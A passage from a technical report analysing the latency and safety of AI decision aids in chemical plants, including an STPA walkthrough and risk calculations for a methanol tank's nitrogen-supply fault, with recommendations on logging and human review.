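The checks caused much of the delay. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds per decision with no check, 28 with the rules and 118 with the simulation. With the simulation check, decisions took 147 minutes over the whole test, and 117 of those minutes went on simulating the plant. A faster simulation would therefore help more than a faster model. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a small batch mixing unit and a stirred reactor. Each call to the language model took only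 two to four seconds, but a complete run averaged 33 to 52 seconds because the system also had to look up plant data, simulate and sometimes try again.

Retrying does not always help. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, the weaker of the two models tested failed in six of ten runs, and no run that needed a second attempt succeeded. A deterministic fallback took over in the failed runs.

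*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier design in which either a fallback or a human operator took over when the AI ran out of attempts. An operator who takes over then has lost the time the AI used. In an invented example using the lognormal model with a σ of 0.8, an operator has ten minutes to respond and a median response time of three minutes.

| When the operator starts | Time left | P(late) |
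|---|---|---|
| At once | 600 s | 0.07 |
| After the AI has tried for 118 s | 482 s | 0.11 |
| After the AI has tried for 405 s | 195 s | 0.46 |

Alerting the operator as soon as the AI starts work avoids this loss, but the operator then has to follow the upset while the AI deals with it. The AI therefore frees less of the operator's attention than the word "autonomous" suggests.

### Which plants are slow enough

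The delay a plant can tolerate depends on the fault as well as the plant. In OperAItor's single plant, the time from the first fault to the stop ranged from seven minutes to more than three hours. Nine of the 18 stops came within 15 minutes, and the other nine took at least 36 minutes. The table shows how much of that time one average decision would have used if the plant had kept running.

| Fault | Fault to plant stop | 8 s decision | 118 s decision | 405 s decision |
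|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump fails | 7 min | 2% | 29% | 98% |
| Condenser loses cooling | 13 min | 1% | 15% | 51% |
| Reflux drum leaks | 36 min | below 1% | 5% | 19% |
| Feed pump fails | 71 min | below 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Pressure sensor reads low | 188 min | below 1% | 1% | 4% |

These shares leave out detection and the process delay. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm that the reflux pump had failed, so a 405-second decision would have come after the plant had stopped.

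A model that takes minutes to respond therefore suits faults that develop over an hour or more, such as a gradual change in the feed, slow fouling or a drifting instrument, in equipment that holds a lot of material or heat. It can also suit batch units that can wait safely between steps. It is too slow for a compressor about to trip, or for any fault that leaves only a few minutes to act. Rosenthal allowed 60 seconds for nearly all decisions in a five-minute cycle, a reasonable pattern for a distillation column under normal control.

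Fixed rules can often handle fast faults, for example by starting a healthy standby within seconds when a pump fails. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model when a rule base already covers the problem or the range of possible faults is narrow. Slow faults usually leave an operator time to decide. Replacing the operator with an AI helps most when faults leave enough time for the AI but too little for a person, and are too varied for rules. In OperAItor, the scenarios with three faults are the most likely to fit, since they stopped the plant in nine to 15 minutes. But two of these three scenarios involved lost cooling, for which no single action worked, and two of the faults in the third were pump failures with a standby available.

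### What the simulations leave out

The most important omission is faulty sensors. Alhazmi added no sensor faults, and the simulated trips responded to the true state of the plant. OperAItor includes a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, but its interlocks also use the true pressure. Its simulation check starts from an exact copy of the plant's true state, so a false reading can mislead the AI but not the check. In a working plant, the AI and the check might both use the same false reading, as the controller and the operators' displays could at Nanjing.

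Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested a sensor fault in the mixing unit, but they assumed that the monitoring system had already given the AI the diagnosis. Even with the diagnosis, the weaker model failed in four of ten runs, mainly because it switched to an unnecessary bypass.

The checks also used good models of the plant. OperAItor's simulation used the same equations as the plant itself. Alhazmi's was less accurate because it was not given the true disturbance, and in at least two of the three trips it predicted that an action was safe when the action later contributed to the trip. A model of a real plant would have further errors, for example because pumps had worn since engineers last calibrated the model.

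Unforeseen faults are harder still to include, because a researcher has to think of a fault before simulating it. Vyas, Gill and colleagues point out that their simulation can test an action only against faults that somebody has modelled. All of Alhazmi's emergencies had a remedy among the prepared components, and he notes that situations without one would be a harder test. A researcher also has to anticipate a problem to add the relevant information to what the AI receives. In one scenario, the model took no action on a change of product grade until Alhazmi added the gap between target and actual grade to its summary, after which it corrected the grade in every run.

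Simulated commands also always arrive, whereas a real command may fail because a loop is in manual or the network connection is lost. The 2025 study by Vyas and Mercangöz included a test on physical equipment, a laboratory kit with two heaters, and found that the AI controlled its temperature about as well as a conventional controller. The kit is much simpler than a distillation column, but it has real sensors.

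The AI model can also change after the tests. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend that a plant fix the exact model version, log it with every decision, and replay recorded faults before accepting an update. This would partly answer the earlier objection that a plant cannot audit a model whose advice may change overnight, though only for faults already on record.

Finally, there are no results for human operators. Alhazmi compared the AI only with automatic controllers and rules, so the scores of 39 and 24 do not show whether a trained operator would have matched the AI, done worse, or avoided the 42 needless actions. The simulators could be used to make this comparison. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest testing operators and agents on the same scenarios with the same information and timing, which would require the simulated plant to keep running while either of them decides.

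## Tracing one recommendation from model output to physical consequence

Simulated plants show what an AI does alone, and most experiments with operators stop once the operator has acted. To judge how dangerous a particular recommendation is, an engineer has to combine the two by finding the ways it can lead to a harmful action, working out how long each step takes, and counting the protection layers that remain. The methanol tank in the formaldehyde simulator is simple enough to analyze this way by hand.

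### Listing the unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems that people and software control together. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that older methods look for components that can fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers had expected the false signals but had left them out of the software's requirements.

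The method has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lays out as a sequence:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the tank, the losses are an implosion and an explosion, and the hazards are low pressure, high pressure and air in the gas space.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information comes back.
3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
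4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the third step, the analyst goes through four ways in which an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the tank.

| Way | Unsafe action by the operator | How an AI aid could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not switch to the backup nitrogen when the main supply has failed and the pump is running | It gives no warning because its flow reading is old |
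| Wrongly given | Cuts the nitrogen flow while the pump is drawing methanol | It recommends the cut because a faulty sensor reads high |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Switches to the backup too late for its gas to arrive | It first recommends something else |
| Held too long or stopped too soon | Leaves a high nitrogen flow on after the pressure has recovered, or returns the pump to full power before the backup is delivering | It does not update its advice |

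Leveson and Thomas ask for five parts in each statement of an unsafe action: who acts, which of the four ways applies, the action, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because cutting the nitrogen flow to zero is dangerous only while the pump is running. "The AI recommends a low flow" therefore does not identify an unsafe action without the pump's state.

The handbook ties control to authority, so an AI aid does not always belong in the table as a controller. In advisory mode it has no authority, and its recommendation counts as information that reaches the operator. Its errors then appear in the fourth step, as reasons why the operator acted wrongly. In closed-loop mode the AI gives commands itself and needs its own table. According to Leveson and Thomas, misplacing the aid usually does little harm because the next step tends to uncover the same scenario.

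For the fourth step, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists what can go wrong at each point in the control loop. Measurements can be inaccurate, late or missing. The controller's picture of the process can be wrong or incomplete, two controllers can give conflicting commands, and the actuator can fail to carry out a command. With an AI aid, the model and the operator each have a picture of the process, and an analyst should ask how each picture could be wrong.

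STPA by design excludes the likelihood of an unsafe action. The analyst lists the action even if a safeguard exists, and does not assume that the operator will notice in time. The resulting list is thorough but does not show which entry deserves attention first, so the timeline and the count of layers are also needed.

The handbook reports that in every comparison its authors know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Because they developed and promote the method, this is weaker evidence than an outside test. MIT also lists a 2024 evaluation in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA tried STPA on real systems and found both benefits and limitations.

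### The tank in numbers

The aid calculates the tank's pressure from the mass of nitrogen and the volume it fills. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the equation as

P = M × 8.314 × 1000 × 298 / (28 × V),

where P is the pressure in pascals, M the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and V the gas volume in cubic metres. (They label 298 as degrees Celsius and 28 as the molecular mass of methanol, but the numbers are right for kelvin and nitrogen.)

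In automatic mode the nitrogen flow is normally 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour, because the nitrogen replaces the volume of liquid that the pump removes. The plant makes 10,000 kilograms an hour of 30 per cent formaldehyde solution, which by a rough calculation takes at least 3,200 kilograms of methanol an hour, or about 4 cubic metres.

Suppose the gas space is 20 cubic metres, an invented figure, and the pressure starts at 1.01 atmospheres. The equation then gives about 23 kilograms of nitrogen. If the flow stops and the pump keeps running, the same gas fills a growing space:

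pressure = 1.01 × 20 / (20 + 4 × hours since the flow stopped).

When the automatic flow control fails, the aid recommends a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and narrows this to 5.6. By 259 seconds, the average time of the last adjustment with the aid, the pressure in the 20-cubic-metre tank would have dropped to 0.996. Flows within the recommended range then lead to quite different recoveries. A flow of 4 only stops the fall, while 5.6 brings the pressure back to 1.01 in about 11 minutes and 7 does so in about 6 minutes.

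The operator also has to reduce the flow afterwards. If the flow stays at 5.6, then about two minutes after the pressure has recovered, it passes 102,600 pascals, the top of the range in which Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the explosion risk at zero. If the pump stops, the pressure reaches that limit in less than a minute. The original recommendation was correct, but following it for too long creates the opposite hazard.

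### How far the pressure can fall

Amazu and colleagues grade each run by how low the pressure gets. A trace of air enters the tank below 0.98 atmospheres, and a larger amount enters below 0.975. At 0.97, a low-low pressure switch shuts the plant down. The tank implodes only if all the protections fail.

The first grade seems to depend on a safety valve, judging by its label in the simulator. Such a valve protects the tank from being crushed by letting outside air in, and the air can then form a flammable mixture. So one of the layers that prevents an implosion removes a barrier against an explosion. An analyst therefore has to count the layers separately for each consequence:

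- Against air entering the tank, nothing automatic remains once the nitrogen has failed. The operator is the only barrier.
- Against an explosion after air has entered, the remaining barrier is the absence of anything to ignite the mixture.
- Against an implosion, both the safety valve and the low-pressure shutdown remain.

### A failed nitrogen supply, second by second

In the simulator's second fault, the main nitrogen supply failed. People took 361 seconds on average to switch to the backup without the aid and 155 seconds with it. The backup takes two minutes to start, so its gas arrives after about 481 seconds without the aid and 275 seconds with it.

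In the 20-cubic-metre tank, the pressure reaches 0.98 after 551 seconds and 0.97 after 742. The operator therefore has to switch by 431 seconds to keep air out, and by 622 to avoid the shutdown. These times assume that no nitrogen flows while the backup starts and that the pump stays at full power.

The average operator responds in time in both cases. The table shows estimates of how often an operator would be late, based on the published means and standard deviations and the lognormal curve.

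| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time of the switch | 361 s | 155 s |
| Backup gas arrives | 481 s | 275 s |
| Pressure at that moment | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Chance of switching too late to keep air out (431 s) | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| Chance of switching too late to avoid a shutdown (622 s) | 0.018 | 0.022 |

The aid cuts the chance of air in the tank to a quarter, but it does not reduce the chance of a shutdown, because a few people who had it took a very long time. With 21 people in each group, the two figures in the last row are indistinguishable, and both could be far off. Amazu and colleagues record an error, not a time, for anyone who never switched, so the averages may leave out the worst cases and the figures may be too low.

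If the operator follows the aid's advice to slow the pump and halves its flow at the moment of switching, the tank loses half as much pressure during those two minutes. This moves the deadline for keeping air out from 431 to 491 seconds, and the operator gives up almost nothing to gain the extra minute.

### A stale sensor value

The aid detects the fault because a low flow is inconsistent with automatic mode. If its flow reading is out of date, the two still appear consistent and it reports nothing. In STPA's terms, the late feedback leads to a required control action not being provided.

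If the data reach the aid five minutes late and every later step takes as long as before, the average switch comes at 455 seconds, the gas arrives at 575, and the pressure has dropped to 0.979, so a trace of air has entered. An operator who ignored the aid and responded to the ordinary alarm would switch at 361 seconds. Without the delay, the aid saves 206 seconds on average, so an operator who waits for it does worse than one with no aid once the data are more than about three and a half minutes old. With a delay of 60 seconds, one of the collection intervals that NIST gives as an example, most of the gain remains.

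Good security can leave an AI system working from old data. CISA and its partners recommend that plants push data out to an AI system instead of giving it standing access to the control network. The system then has only the data it last received, and if a transfer stops, those values may still look normal. It should therefore check the time stamp on every reading and tell the operator when it no longer has current data.

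### A wrong diagnosis accepted at once

Suppose the aid had not corrected its first diagnosis, a failed control valve, and had advised opening the valve by hand. An operator who accepted this advice after 63 seconds, the average time people with the aid took to switch the valve to manual, would have responded very quickly. The valve would have opened, but no nitrogen would have come through.

From then on, the operator has 368 seconds to discover the mistake and switch to the backup before air enters, and 559 seconds before the plant shuts down. An operator who checks the measured flow, which stays at zero, has ample time. One who watches only the pressure could easily wait too long, because pressure recovers slowly even when the advice is correct. If the operator waits ten minutes, the plant shuts down about a minute before the backup gas would have arrived.

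If the system showed a prediction next to its advice, such as a flow of 5.6 within 20 seconds, the operator could catch the mistake early, because the flow responds much sooner than the pressure. This works only if the flow reading is accurate.

### A correct diagnosis accepted late

An operator can also respond late to correct advice. Suppose the aid correctly names the failed supply, but the operator first checks the advice against the longer on-screen procedure, as some participants did, and switches after 450 seconds. The gas arrives at 570 seconds, when the pressure has dropped to 0.979. The result is almost the same as with five-minute-old data.

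Halving the pump's flow at 450 seconds, together with the switch, would have kept the pressure at 0.982 and the air out. An aid that tracks the remaining time could recommend the pump change first as the deadline approaches. The best recommendation changes between one minute and seven, so an operator who responds late needs the updated one.

| Case | Switch to backup | Gas arrives | Lowest pressure | Result |
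|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, average time | 361 s | 481 s | 0.984 | No air |
| Aid, average time | 155 s | 275 s | 0.995 | No air |
| Data five minutes old, operator waits for the aid | 455 s | 575 s | 0.979 | Trace of air |
| Wrong diagnosis at 63 s, noticed ten minutes later | 663 s | 783 s | 0.970 | Shutdown at 742 s |
| Correct diagnosis, accepted late | 450 s | 570 s | 0.979 | Trace of air |
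| The same, with the pump at half flow | 450 s | 570 s | 0.982 | No air |

### From scenarios to a risk figure

To compare scenarios, an engineer can multiply how often the upset happens by the chance that it gets past the operator, the chance that it gets past the other layers, and the harm:

risk = frequency × [P(advice right) × P(late) + P(advice wrong) × P(accepted)] × P(remaining layers fail) × harm.

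The part in square brackets restates the earlier formula for the operator's credit. "Late" means too late to prevent the particular consequence, and "accepted" means the operator follows the wrong advice and does not correct it in time.

For the failed nitrogen supply, the inputs are as follows. Most are illustrative.

- The main supply fails once in ten years (invented).
- The aid's advice is wrong in 5 per cent of these failures (invented).
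- Operators accept wrong advice 43 per cent of the time, as the students did in AutoCAMS.
- The chances of a late response come from the table for the failed supply.
- After air has entered, something ignites it in one case in a hundred. After the pressure has passed 0.97, the remaining protections fail in one case in a hundred (both invented).
- The harm is $1 million for either consequence, which is the aid's own cost for a tank explosion.

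For an explosion with the aid, this gives

0.1 × (0.95 × 0.055 + 0.05 × 0.43) × 0.01 × $1,000,000 ≈ $74 a year.

Without the aid, the bracket contains only the chance of a late response, 0.22.

| Consequence | Chance of getting past the operator, no aid | With the aid | Expected loss a year, no aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion after air enters | 0.22 | 0.074 | $220 | $74 |
| Implosion after the pressure passes 0.97 | 0.018 | 0.042 | $18 | $42 |
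| Total | | | $238 | $116 |

The aid halves the total risk but more than doubles the risk of implosion. Almost all of that increase comes from wrong advice, because the chance of a late response is about the same with or without the aid. If an implosion did more than about six times as much harm as an explosion, the aid would increase the total expected harm.

### The break-even error rate

The error rate at which the aid stops helping follows from setting the two chances of failure equal. If w is the probability that the advice is wrong,

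w = (failure without aid − late with aid) / (accepted − late with aid).

For air in the tank, this gives (0.22 − 0.055) / (0.43 − 0.055) = 0.44. The aid could be wrong almost 44% of the time and still keep more air out than an operator working alone. A shutdown has no break-even error rate, because even perfect advice would not have reduced the chance of a late response.

These results depend on two assumptions in the formula. It counts an operator who rejects wrong advice as a success, which favours the aid because that operator still has to find the right answer with less time left. It also assumes that an unaided operator's only possible mistake is being late, which biases the results against the aid. Students who worked by hand in AutoCAMS ordered the wrong repair about 9 per cent of the time. The table shows the results with each assumption relaxed in turn.

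| Assumptions | Break-even, air in the tank | Break-even, shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as it stands | 0.44 | None |
| Operators who reject wrong advice lose 90 seconds and then respond as if they had no aid | 0.24 | None |
| Unaided operators also take a wrong action 9 per cent of the time | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Operators' unaided error rate therefore matters as much as the model's accuracy, and plants seldom know it. The 9 per cent rate from AutoCAMS may be too high, because a wrong repair there only lost time.

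The same approach shows when checking is worth the time. Suppose operators spend 90 seconds checking every recommendation, which lowers the share of wrong advice they accept from 43 to 20 per cent (the 20 is invented). The delay raises the chance of acting too late to keep air out from 0.055 to 0.091. Checking then lowers the overall chance of letting air in only if the advice is wrong in more than about 14 per cent of upsets. If it is wrong in 5 per cent, operators who always check let air in more often than those who never do. On a tank that allowed twice as much time, the same check would add very little risk, so a plant should set its rule on checking for each type of upset.

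### Shared causes and linked terms

Like layer-of-protection analysis, the formula assumes that its terms are independent. Suppose instead that in every case of wrong advice, the sensor whose error caused it also feeds the low-pressure shutdown, and no other protection works. The shutdown then fails whenever the operator accepts the bad advice. The expected loss from implosion rises about fiftyfold, from $42 to about $2,200 a year, although the aid's error rate and the shutdown's average reliability have changed little. An engineer should therefore trace every sensor in the loop before filling in any numbers.

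The operator's terms are linked too. An operator in a hurry is less likely to be late and more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, so training that speeds people up may raise P(accepted). The advice is also more likely to be wrong in an unfamiliar upset, when operators respond most slowly. Multiplying averages hides both effects. A better approach is to calculate the risk for each scenario on the STPA list and add the results.

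The formula also assumes that an upset has already happened, but wrong advice during normal running can cause one. If the aid wrongly recommended a cut in the nitrogen flow once a month, and operators carried out one such recommendation in a hundred, they would cause an upset 0.12 times a year, more often than the supply fails in the example. An engineer needs a second calculation for these cases, with the rate of harmful advice in place of the upset frequency.

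Leveson and Thomas would object to the whole calculation. They argue that probabilities suit random events, and that software and people do not behave randomly. A faulty rule in the aid produces the same wrong recommendation every time it receives the same inputs, so "wrong 5 per cent of the time" describes how often those inputs occur. That is a good reason not to present $116 a year as the tank's risk. The formula is still useful for finding which term matters most and how far off an estimate could be before the decision changes. The plant should design against every scenario on the STPA list, even if it has no credible number.

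### What a plant should log

Most of the missing numbers concern the operator, and a plant can record more of them than it usually does. The simulator's log is a good example. According to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), it includes the tank pressure, both nitrogen flows, whether each valve was in manual, and which displays the participant opened. It also includes the text of every recommendation and whether the participant adopted it.

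| Term in the formula | What to log |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The start of every upset, taken from the process data, including those that settled without action |
| Advice right or wrong | The full recommendation, the model version, the readings it used and the age of each; later, an engineer's verdict |
| Late | When the fault began, when the advice appeared, when the operator first moved a valve, and when the process responded |
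| Accepted | The advised value next to the value the operator set, and whether the operator later reversed it |
| Remaining layers | Which alarms, trips and valves were out of service, and which of them share a sensor with the aid |
| Harm | The lowest or highest value the process reached, even when nothing went wrong |

A yes-or-no acceptance field cannot show that an operator set 5.0 when the aid proposed 5.6, or that the operator had already decided on 5.6 before seeing the proposal. The age of each reading also matters, because without it an investigator cannot tell whether a bad recommendation came from a stale value or a faulty model.

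CISA and its partners ask plants to give the AI its own identity in the log, distinct from any person or machine. This is essential in approval mode, because if the system moves a valve under the operator's name, nobody can tell from the log whether the operator or the AI chose the value. The agencies also want AI vendors that learn a product can give improper advice to tell their customers, which would help a plant revise its estimate of P(advice wrong) before an accident.

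Some terms can't be estimated from one plant's logs. If the supply fails once in ten years and the advice is wrong in 5 per cent of failures, a plant would see wrong advice during this upset about once in 200 years. A company with 500 similar tanks would see two or three cases a year and could start to estimate how often operators accept it. Everyone else has to rely on drills that include wrong advice, and should treat the 43 per cent from students as a placeholder until they have drill results.

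Logs also help only if someone reads them. Amazu and colleagues point out that plants store operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. They add that one gas producer had recorded its data in a way that made it hard to extract any measure of behaviour. Hospitals have had a similar problem with software that advises doctors. An STPA study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which MIT published in 2025, found seven recurring weaknesses, including unused or delayed feedback and clinical rules with no clear owner. A plant that installs an AI aid should name someone to review its wrong and rejected recommendations, and give that person the authority to switch it off.
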